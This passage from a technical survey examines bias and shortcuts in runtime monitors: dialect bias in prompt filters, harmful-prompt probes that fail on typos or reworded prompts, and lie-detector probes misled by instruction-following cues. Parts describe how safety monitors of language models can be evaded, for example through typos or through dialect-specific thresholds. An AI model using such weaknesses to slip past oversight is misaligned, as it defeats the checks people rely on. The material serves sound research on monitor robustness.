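*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warns that bias in the data could also affect how a detector treats groups of people. If the examples of anomalies show more men than women, the detector may apply different standards to the two sexes.

### Biased labels

Label bias is a particular concern for filters that look for harmful text, because their training data record people's judgments. Researchers first documented it in classifiers for offensive posts on Twitter. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labeled tweets. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them.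 In the smaller collection, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42.

Classifiers trained on the tweets reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for White-aligned English. Accuracy did not show the problem in the smaller collection, where it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%).

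These false alarm rates assume that the collections' own labels are correct. If an annotator wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct, so the actual false alarm rates could be higher.

Sap and colleagues tested how much annotators contribute to bias by collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, annotators rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference must have come from the instructions. About three quarters of the annotators described themselves as White, so the exact figures may not apply to other annotators.

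*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked higher toxicity ratings for African American English to annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs. The annotators' racial identity did not affect those ratings. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets and found evidence of racial bias in all five.

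Newer safety data have questionable labels too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter for language models, lists requests that an English benchmark labels harmful but that are safe under the filter's own rules, such as "Tell me a joke about men". A filter trained on such labels would learn to block harmless humor, and a filter that correctly allowed it would lose points on the benchmark.

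### Shortcuts in prompt filters

Better labels would not remove every bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can associate a dialect with abuse even if every annotation is correct. The same can happen with a group's name. Suppose 1,000 training prompts mention a particular religion, and 800 of them are hateful because the team collected its examples from places where people attack that religion. A classifier that reads only the religion's name would learn to give every prompt containing it a 0.8 probability of being hateful. If only 1% of the prompts that mention the religion are hateful once the monitor is in use, 99% of the alarms the name triggers are false.

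*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that researchers described this effect in 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) lists "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish" among the terms that have raised false alarm rates. It also describes a similar error in contract checking, where classifiers mistake lawful descriptions of a service for unlawful waivers of liability. Multilingual filters can also learn to rely on the writing system as a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data designed to prevent non-Latin script alone from raising the score.

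Researchers can test for such effects by changing a prompt's wording while keeping its meaning. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Not Safe for All* for filters that check requests to image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects. The table gives results for an open-source filter, NSFW-T, and for OpenAI's Moderation API.

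| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T gave a harmless description of an unmade bed a score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. OpenAI's filter, by contrast, flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts, whatever the dialect, but caught fewer harmful ones in most of the dialects. One filter can therefore block speakers of a dialect needlessly while another protects them less well.

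NSFW-T seems to react to particular words or spellings, since unfamiliar text alone does not explain its false alarms. Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard prompts until the output of the text encoder CLIP changed as much as it had with the dialect. These errors changed the filter's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. The filter was not biased against every dialect, since Indian English made almost no difference and Jamaican English lowered the rate. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so the figures may differ for prompts that people write themselves.

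A test can also exaggerate a bias by giving some groups harder examples. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model used as a hate-speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms behind the 10.4% figure involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Flagging these words still harms the people who use them among themselves, but it does not show that GLM flags any mention of the group. Gaps between groups in the share of hate speech missed mostly remained with matched sentences.

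### Features the network does not use

An autoencoder's features can differ from the network's even when the training data has good coverage and correct labels. Ferreira and colleagues call this mismatch a possible "additional bias". Suppose fresh snow covers the fields beside a road but not the road itself. An autoencoder may copy the snow badly and raise an alarm, although the road classifier relies mainly on the road surface and answers correctly. A patch of ice in the car's lane might change the classifier's answer but cover too few pixels to add much to the reconstruction error, so the monitor could miss the mistake. Adding more images of snow and ice might reduce both problems, but the two networks could still rely on different features.

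### Broader reference data

Collecting more of the missing inputs reduces coverage bias, but a single bell curve can fit the combined data poorly. In the brightness example, fitting the curve to equal numbers of day and night images would give a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 31.6. The monitor would then accept everything between about 7 and 133 and flag fewer than 0.1% of the images in either group. But it would give the best possible score to a brightness of 70, which is three standard deviations from both the day and the night average. A mixture of two bell curves avoids this problem, as it does for encoder features.

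Kim and colleagues tested broader training data on a text classifier with the same architecture as NSFW-T. When trained only on standard English, the classifier had a mean accuracy of 95.0%, but its lowest group accuracy was 68.2%. Its false alarm rates for the five dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal shares of all six varieties removed this gap and raised the lowest group accuracy to 99.95%. Even replacing 1% of the standard English prompts with dialect prompts reduced the gap to about 0.1 points.

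When dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the data, the gap was 5.2 points. Drawing equal numbers from each group during training reduced it to 3.0, but the results varied so much between training runs that the size of this gain is uncertain. The test was also fairly easy because the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, and because the harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, which the classifier may partly have learned to recognize. Real dialect writing is probably harder to cover with so few examples.

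The medical results are less encouraging. Frotscher and colleagues found that adding healthy brain scans brought only modest gains, and Meissen and colleagues found performance gaps between patient groups even when the training X-rays were balanced.

Collecting balanced data in every language would be expensive, so some developers rely on similarities between languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter intended for 100 languages. Its developers grouped the languages into clusters and trained the filter on 13 widely used languages, using machine translations of existing safety data. But translation often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for judging safety, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabelSafe*.

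Zhao and colleagues instead had language models write examples directly in each of 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. They kept an example only if at least four of five models gave it the same safety label. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time on average. Comparing the models' labels cannot reveal a bias that all the models share, and removing disputed examples leaves a filter with fewer borderline cases to learn from.

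### Separate thresholds for each group

Another remedy is to judge each input against its own group. In the brightness example, the team would fit one bell curve to the day images and another to the night images. With a threshold of two standard deviations, day images pass between 80 and 120 and night images between 20 and 60. About 4.6% of the images in each group then raise an alarm, so the overall rate is the same whatever the share of night images. The monitor also becomes stricter by day, so a daytime image with a brightness of 70, which used to pass, now raises an alarm.

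The monitor must use something other than brightness, such as a clock, to assign each image to the day or night group. Otherwise, a daytime image that a faulty camera has darkened to a brightness of 40 passes as a normal night image. A clock also causes errors, because a tunnel can be as dark at noon as a road is at night.

Meissen and colleagues raise the general objections that often nobody has recorded which group an input belongs to, and that the number of thresholds multiplies as a team combines groups. With two light conditions, four kinds of weather and five types of road, the road monitor would need 40 thresholds. If 5% of 2,000 reference images show night scenes, the team has 100 images for the 20 night thresholds, an average of five each, which is far too few to estimate a 5% false alarm rate.

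The recorded groups may also be the wrong ones. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes an automatic search for groups of medical images on which a classifier does badly. The search consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, compared with around 90% in most groups. Sorting the images by recorded details did not reveal such weak groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that, in all four collections tested, the choice of groups strongly affected the results of two methods that rebalance data or change the training objective.

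If a prompt filter had separate thresholds and tolerated higher scores in one dialect, people could get harmful requests past it by writing them in that dialect. Changing the shared threshold would not solve the problem either. *How AI Fails* (2025) shows that a toxicity model had a higher false alarm rate for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes.

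*FairOD* avoids separate thresholds by training an autoencoder to flag groups at equal rates, so the monitor does not need each input's group label once deployed. Ding and colleagues found that this worked when one group was much smaller than the other, but less well when some members of one group had features typical of the other. Equal alarm rates are also the wrong goal if faults are more common in one group, for example if a camera fails more often at night.

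### Recalibration on data from use

Recalibration means resetting the monitor with inputs from the deployed system. The simplest version changes only the threshold. In the original brightness example, 40% of the inputs in use are night images and 40% of all inputs raise an alarm. To bring that down to 5%, the team must raise the threshold from 2 standard deviations to about 4.2. The monitor then accepts any brightness between about 29 and 165. It still raises false alarms on about 12.5% of night images and almost no day images, and it now accepts a daytime image that a faulty camera has darkened to a brightness of 40.

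Refitting separate bell curves to recent day and night images would work better if most of those images are sound. If the camera has been failing for weeks, the refitted monitor may treat its dark images as normal, so someone has to check a sample of the recent images before the team uses them.

Even checked and varied data may not produce a threshold that works everywhere. Frotscher and colleagues set their threshold using 92 separate brain scans that included every type of damage in the main test, but false alarm rates still differed greatly between three collections of scans from healthy people. The researchers suggest adapting thresholds to the individual or to demographic details, which would again require estimating many thresholds from few examples.

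For text filters, a team can instead correct specific errors with written exceptions. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* describes a method that learns these exceptions, and conditions that limit each one, from examples without retraining the model. An exception could allow a prompt that mentions a religion unless it also contains a threat. People can read and check these rules, but the method still needs correctly labeled examples that reveal the error.

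### Encoders trained on wider data

An encoder pretrained on varied images may represent night scenes well even if the team has few night images of its own. But the team fits the monitor to its own reference images, so night scenes can have accurate features and still count as rare. A density monitor would then flag them for the same reason as in the example with two peaks.

The encoder can also bring in biases from its own training. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a published chest X-ray encoder using 127,118 images from 42,884 patients. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* summarizes the results as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, at a threshold that gave an overall false alarm rate of 20%. For recognizing X-rays without any finding, this difference was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women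 than the average across groups. For detecting fluid around the lungs, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports larger gaps for a model trained on both images and text. On X-rays from a different country, the rate of missed diagnoses differed by more than 5% between women and men for 31 of 48 findings. For 45 of the 48, it differed by more than 20% between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both studies show that broad pretraining does not guarantee features that work equally well for every group. Because they tested diagnosis, they do not show how many false alarms a monitor built on these encoders would raise.

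## Whether activation monitors avoid the bias

Bias can enter an activation monitor through the reference data a team must fit it to, or through the training data of the network whose activations it reads. The monitor should still not react to features the network doesn't use, so it seems to avoid some of the bias of a monitor that reads only inputs.

In the day-and-night example, the brightness monitor raises an alarm on 99% of night images, although the network gets only 2% of them wrong. The team could replace this monitor with an activation monitor fitted to the same training images, 5% of which show night scenes. How often the new monitor would raise an alarm on night images depends on what the network has learned to do with brightness.

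### A network that ignores brightness

Suppose the monitored layer responds only to differences between neighboring pixels, as an edge detector does. If nightfall lowers every pixel value by the same amount, the layer produces the same activations at night as during the day. The monitor then raises alarms equally often on both kinds of image, even if the reference data contain few or no night images. In practice, darkness also reduces contrast, so the activations would still shift somewhat.

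An experiment with colored digits shows that training data can affect how strongly a network's activations align with color. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) trained one network on digits whose color matched their class 95% of the time and another on digits whose color was unrelated to their class. They then split each network's activations into recurring components. At least one component aligned strongly with color in the first network, but every component aligned only weakly with it in the second, even though the images were just as colorful. The networks were small and the task was artificial, and weak alignment does not prove that all information about color had disappeared.

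### A network that represents brightness

A network can answer correctly at night and still represent brightness, perhaps because it relies on headlights in dark scenes and shadows in bright ones. Suppose one unit's activation is a tenth of the image's mean brightness. A single bell curve fitted to this unit has the same problem as one fitted to brightness itself, so the monitor again flags 99% of night images.

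A box monitor on the same unit would accept most night images, but a single box would also accept values that are unusual both by day and by night. The team therefore has much the same choice of scoring rule as with an input monitor.

Typos have a similar effect on monitors of language models, although the models themselves usually understand a prompt despite a few typos. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the activations at the end of the user's message. They then changed about three characters per prompt, mostly near the end. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe detected 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The typos mainly caused misses, whereas the night images caused false alarms.

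A typo changed the activations sharply at the affected token, but most of the change faded within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. This reduced the loss in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6, whereas training the probe on prompts with typos reduced it only to 3.7. Typos throughout a prompt were harder to deal with. When every second word contained one, a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost 4.5 points, and one that combined information from the whole message lost 16.8.

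### A network that relies on a shortcut

Suppose nearly all the night images in the network's training set show empty roads, so the network learns to treat darkness as a sign of "clear road". A unit near the output might then have an activation of 5 both for daytime images of an empty road and for any dark image. If a pedestrian crosses at night, the unit's activation is still 5 and the network outputs "clear road". The activation monitor raises no alarm because this activation is typical of "clear road" images. The brightness monitor would have caught nearly all such errors, because it flags almost every night image.

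In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) measured how shortcuts affect the detection of unfamiliar images. One of their networks sorted waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In the main comparison, the background matched the type of bird 70% of the time. They tested the monitors on landscapes without birds, which contain the shortcut but not the object, and on unrelated images such as house numbers.

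Similar tests used faces and colored digits. The face network learned to recognize gray hair from photographs in which 83% of the gray-haired people were men, and its shortcut images showed bald men. The table gives the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that each monitor accepted.

| Training images | Score | Unfamiliar images with the shortcut | Other unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
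| Birds | Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Faces | Softmax confidence | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| Faces | Mahalanobis distance | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Colored digits | Softmax confidence | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| Colored digits | Mahalanobis distance | 15.0% | 0.04% |

Reading activations almost solved the problem for unrelated images, but it helped little for birds and faces when the shortcut was present. A team that tested its bird monitor only on unrelated images would think it nearly perfect. The landscapes may have been hard to detect because the network classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

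The shortcut does not explain all of these misses. Ming and colleagues also varied how often the background matched the bird, this time using a score based on the network's outputs. The monitor accepted 59.9% of the birdless landscapes even when the background was unrelated to the bird, probably because they resemble the training images in many other ways. With a 90% match it accepted 74.4%, but results varied so much between training runs that the size of this increase is uncertain. The increase was larger for house numbers, from 15.3% to 43.9%.

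They also prove that a shortcut can make a network as confident as one likes about an image without the object. In their model, the object and the background each contribute evidence for a class. If two classes are equally common and the object contributes nothing, the probability of the class that the background favors is

1 / (1 + e^(−2βs))

where s is the strength of the shortcut in the image and β is the weight the network gives it. With β = 1, a strength of 2.3 is enough for a probability of 0.99. The proof covers a classifier that works consistently across several environments, so collecting images from more places does not necessarily remove the shortcut. It concerns the network's output, so for activation monitors the evidence is the experiments.

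### Later tests on images

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 existing monitors on five image collections with shortcuts. Averaged over the collections, the AUROC was 0.80 for a nearest-neighbor monitor, 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.62 for softmax confidence. But monitors that use activations did not always do better than those that use outputs. On a collection with 100 classes, the AUROC was 0.58 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.83 for softmax confidence. Bald men were difficult for every method, and the best existing monitor reached 0.58 on them.

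Zohrabi and colleagues also compared pretrained networks with versions they had trained further on Waterbirds. The extra training generally made detection worse, especially for monitors that read activations. A separate encoder that was never trained on the biased images may therefore provide better features than the monitored network. They made this comparison only on Waterbirds, whose images are artificial composites.

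Summarizing a monitor's reference data by its average can make the problem worse. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to the background. A dog on grass gives activations of (1, 1), a dog on snow gives (1, −1), and an empty lawn gives (0, 1). If 90% of the reference dogs are on grass, their average is (1, 0.8). The dog on snow is 1.8 away from this average and the empty lawn only 1.02, so the monitor would flag a legitimate picture of a dog before a picture with no dog.

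With separate averages for dogs on grass and dogs on snow, the typical dog on snow has a distance of 0 and the lawn a distance of 1. Zohrabi and colleagues find such groups without labels for the background. They compute one average per class and assign each training image to the class with the nearest average. Misclassified images often belong to a rare group, so Zohrabi and colleagues use these images to start separate averages, then regroup the images around the new averages. This method had the best average AUROC, 0.85, but its AUROC on bald men was only 0.62.

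### Probes that respond to wording

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it can also pick up shortcuts that the monitored network does not rely on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections, but they often missed most of the harmful prompts in other collections. For example, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 99.5% on the collections it was trained on but caught only 29% and 42% of the harmful prompts in two new ones.

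A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar collections, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that a probe detects harm. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". They then had the harmless versions rephrased. The table shows the share of prompts from one collection that the probes classified correctly.

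| Monitored model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column means that the probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless prompts. Since rephrasing removed most of these false alarms, the probes must have relied heavily on the structure of the prompts. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Reading a different layer did not solve the problem on new collections, nor did a different type of classifier solve it on the rewritten prompts.

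When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This part of their argument is weaker because they report accuracy on the original collections, where word counts also work well.

The probes' training data were also unusually narrow, with at most 500 prompts from each collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 collections and tested probes on each collection after training them on the others. For Llama 3.1, the AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from collections used in training and 0.912 on prompts from collections left out of training. Broader data thus helped a great deal but did not eliminate the gap, and neither did reweighting the examples or removing the activation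 directions that identified a collection.

Many of these collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could get the right label just by recognizing the collection. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection from the raw activations with 89% accuracy, but this does not prove that the probes relied on the same information. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) notes that the earlier tests did not show that the shortcuts identified in the activations caused the gap. Probes may also do worse on new collections because the attacks in them are different.

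Some probes pick up more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a request requires, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes got all three parts of the prediction right for 60% of the requests, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used words, short phrases or features from a separate text encoder. The activations therefore gave the probes information that these classifiers missed, though the probes still made frequent errors.

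### Probes that detect the wrong concept

Lie detectors give clearer evidence of shortcuts, because researchers can create tests in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes meant to detect when a language model says something false. In one test, the model had to write the answer to a sum inside square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. On the largest model tested, all but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests.

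In another test, the model played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In one version, the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so the model's instructions revealed which answers were false. Most probes seemed to work in this version. Von Klinski and colleagues removed the clue by placing both true and false answers after the character's instructions. The AUROC of one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, although two others hardly changed.

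They then trained a new probe, adding examples in which the model had instructions to answer incorrectly, so following instructions was no longer a sign of truth in the training data. The new probe was still linear and had the same kind of access to the model, but reached 0.98 on the test with the characters. It also passed the test with the brackets, which is less surprising because the team had designed the training data to remove that shortcut. Other shortcuts probably remain. On another model, an earlier probe passed all three tests for specific shortcuts but reached only 0.17 on the characters.

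Instructing the monitored model to classify the prompt can also help. David and Fomin added such an instruction and read the activations after it. On unfamiliar collections, this raised the average AUROC by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model, but by only 0.006 for a Qwen model that already did well. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not come from naming the kind of prompt to look for.

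The monitored model's weaknesses can also carry over to a probe. Kramár and colleagues note that language models have trouble with long texts and multi-turn conversations, so they find it unsurprising that probes, which read those models' activations, do too.

### Using activations to find a bias

Access to activations can also help a team identify the shortcut its network has learned. The method Vitry and colleagues used on colored digits does this with an audit set, a separate collection of images with correct class labels. The team doesn't have to label the backgrounds or know the shortcut in advance.

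The method first splits the network's activations into components, which people can interpret by looking at the image patches that activate each one most. For the images that the network misclassified, it then calculates how the activations would have to change to make the correct answer more likely. If the network relies on water to recognize waterbirds, the correction should add the water component to the activations for waterbirds that the network missed and remove it from those for landbirds that the network mistook for waterbirds.

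Each component's score is the average of the net share of missed waterbirds to which the correction adds the component and the net share of false waterbirds from which it removes the component. Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, components above this threshold mostly represented backgrounds.

To check that these components mattered, the researchers removed them from the activations while the network ran. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of components at random lowered it slightly, to 43.7%. On faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, though the components there matched gender only weakly and often showed hair or makeup. Removing components did not consistently help on colored digits, possibly because color and shape shared the same components.

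An input monitor gives the same score whether the bird classifier relies on the background or ignores it, so the score cannot reveal such a shortcut. Gao proves that activations contain no information about a case beyond what is in the complete input, but activations can still show how a particular network uses that information.

A team without access to activations could instead swap the backgrounds of some images and check whether the network's answers change. This requires only the outputs, but the team must first suspect that the network relies on the background. The activation method can suggest what to test, although it needs enough misclassified images and an audit set in which the shortcut appears. It also needs the correct answers, so a team can use it to inspect a network before or between periods of use, but not to replace a monitor.

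### Which biases remain

An activation monitor avoids false alarms caused by input features that have no effect on the monitored layer. It still has coverage bias when a rare kind of input produces unusual activations, even if the network handles that input well. A probe also learns any label bias and shortcuts in its training examples. Better examples can reduce these problems, as they can for an input monitor.

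The network's own shortcuts are another source of bias, which better reference data may not remove. In the earlier faulty-camera example, the network learned from badly labeled images that unusually dark daytime scenes show a clear road. Suppose the team fits both kinds of monitor to a separate, carefully checked set of daytime images. The brightness monitor flags about 98% of the dark images. But if the network gives those images the same activations as images of a clear road, the activation monitor accepts them despite its clean reference data.

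## Unusual inputs, wrong answers and what only the network can reveal

The brightness monitor flags the faulty camera's images because they are unusually dark for daytime, and it would flag them even if the network handled them well. Such a monitor detects inputs unlike the reference data (novelty), but a team usually wants to detect inputs the network gets wrong (failure). Novelty and failure often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

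*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | An ordinary photograph of a cat, classified as a cat | An ordinary photograph of a frog, classified as something else |
| Out-of-distribution | The cat photograph at four times the brightness, still classified as a cat | A dinosaur, which belongs to none of the network's classes |

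A perfect novelty monitor flags everything in the bottom row, and a perfect failure monitor flags everything in the right-hand column. The novelty monitor therefore raises a false alarm on the bright cat and misses the frog. Such false alarms can be very common. In a runway-detection test in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an input monitor rejected about 95% of images with heavy artificial fog, although the network handled 71% of all the foggy images correctly.

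Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. If f(x) is the network's answer and t(x) is the correct one, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = t(x)}

A perfect failure monitor accepts the inputs in D_f and flags all others. Another network f′ usually has a different scope, so it needs a different monitor. A perfect novelty monitor depends only on where the data came from, so it is the same for both networks.

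The boundary of the bottom row is also hard to draw. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. These figures don't mark the point at which a photograph stops being in-distribution. It is usually much clearer whether the network's answer is right, and researchers can check this against the labels they already have. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) had instead separated the decision to reject an input from the network's prediction.

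### How many errors perfect novelty detection would catch

To test their argument, Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect novelty monitor would catch. Nobody can build one, but researchers who mix two image collections know which collection each image came from, so they can simulate its alarms. The team combined each of three familiar collections with nine unfamiliar ones. Of the nine, three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of familiar images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests.

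When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, none of the alarms was false, because the network had no right answer available. But in most of these tests the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. In the tests with altered images, it generally missed a larger share of errors, and many of its alarms were false because the network still recognized many of those images.

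The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, as the CIFAR-10 network did. It makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 errors on 10,000 images of new classes, so perfect novelty detection catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 images of new classes, perfect novelty detection catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. In a system that rarely receives images of new classes, novelty detection could therefore miss a much larger share of errors than these experiments suggest.

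Which monitor was best also depended on the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all 54 tests. A box monitor caught clearly the largest share of the network's errors, but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. All six monitors read activations or outputs, so this comparison doesn't show whether input monitors do better or worse.

The goal also determines whether a team should leave misclassified images out of the reference data, as builders of activation monitors often do. A novelty monitor should still accept the 127 images that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified among its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images, a simple box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal and also notes that training sets often contain images the network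 gets wrong.

### When no answer is right

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also supports judging monitors by how well they detect failures, and argues that assuming every failure comes from a new class is unrealistic for most applications. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reply that detecting new classes remains useful, especially for systems that continue to learn after deployment. A team running such a system wants to find images of new classes to label and add to the training data. A failure monitor would mix these images with ordinary mistakes, such as the misclassified frog.

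The two goals also conflict less for new classes. The network cannot classify a dinosaur correctly, so a correct novelty alarm is always a correct failure alarm. Knowing that the input belongs to a new class helps a team choose a response. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, that response should not depend on getting a better estimate of the right answer. A backup camera might help the road classifier with a noisy image, but even a perfect picture of a dog fits none of the classifier's three classes.

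Existing monitors are not especially good at this task. Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that were missing from a network's training data, choosing images that otherwise resembled the training photographs. They tested nine monitors that read activations or outputs, on 13 network designs. The newer monitors detected the new classes little better than softmax confidence did, and responded more strongly to changes in visual style. For example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the network's answer, but two of the monitors rated the image as much less familiar.

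A network's activations can be a poor place to look for new classes, because the network has to learn only the features that separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the activations for dogs and cats overlapped heavily. The difference between a dog and a cat is still in the image, so an input monitor with a suitable encoder could detect it.

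Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it an advantage no real monitor would have. On a difficult set of new classes, its AUROC was still below 0.95, even with the largest encoder they tested. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Guérin and several colleagues have since assigned novelty to monitors that read the input and failure to monitors that read activations or outputs. They reason that unusual activations can come from an unusual input or from a mistake by the network, and an alarm does not distinguish between them. A team that wants to catch both novelty and failure has to divide its alarms between the two. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*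 (2023) proves that even the best possible rule for rejecting inputs involves this trade-off.

### One monitor for two networks

An input monitor that ignores the network gives an image the same score whichever network it is used with, which limits how many failures it can catch. Suppose a team runs two networks, A and B, on the same inputs. Each gets 10% of the inputs wrong, and no input causes an error in both. The team uses one input monitor for both and sets its threshold to flag 10% of inputs.

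Let S be the set of inputs the monitor flags, let E_A and E_B be the sets that A and B get wrong, and let P be the share of all inputs that a set contains. The monitor catches a share P(S ∩ E_A) / 0.1 of A's errors and P(S ∩ E_B) / 0.1 of B's. The average of the two is

[P(S ∩ E_A) + P(S ∩ E_B)] / 0.2

Because E_A and E_B do not overlap, the sum in the brackets counts each flagged input at most once. The sum therefore cannot exceed P(S), which is 0.1, so the average is at most 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%.

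With 1,000 inputs, the monitor raises 100 alarms, but A and B together make 200 different errors. It could catch all of A's errors and none of B's, or half of each. Flagging 20% of the inputs could catch every error, but half of the alarms would be false for each network. A separate monitor for each network could in principle catch all of that network's errors while flagging only 10% of the inputs.

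Real networks share some errors, because some inputs are hard for any network. Suppose a fraction ω of each network's errors also defeats the other network. Flagging a shared error counts for both networks, so the best monitor flags those inputs first and spends its remaining alarms on errors that only one network makes. The most it can catch on average is then

(1 + ω) / 2

This limit is 50% when the networks share no errors, 80% when they share 60% of them and 100% when they share them all. It does not apply to an activation monitor, which can give the same image different scores for A and B. However, the proof does not guarantee that an activation monitor would catch more errors, since its score could also predict them poorly.

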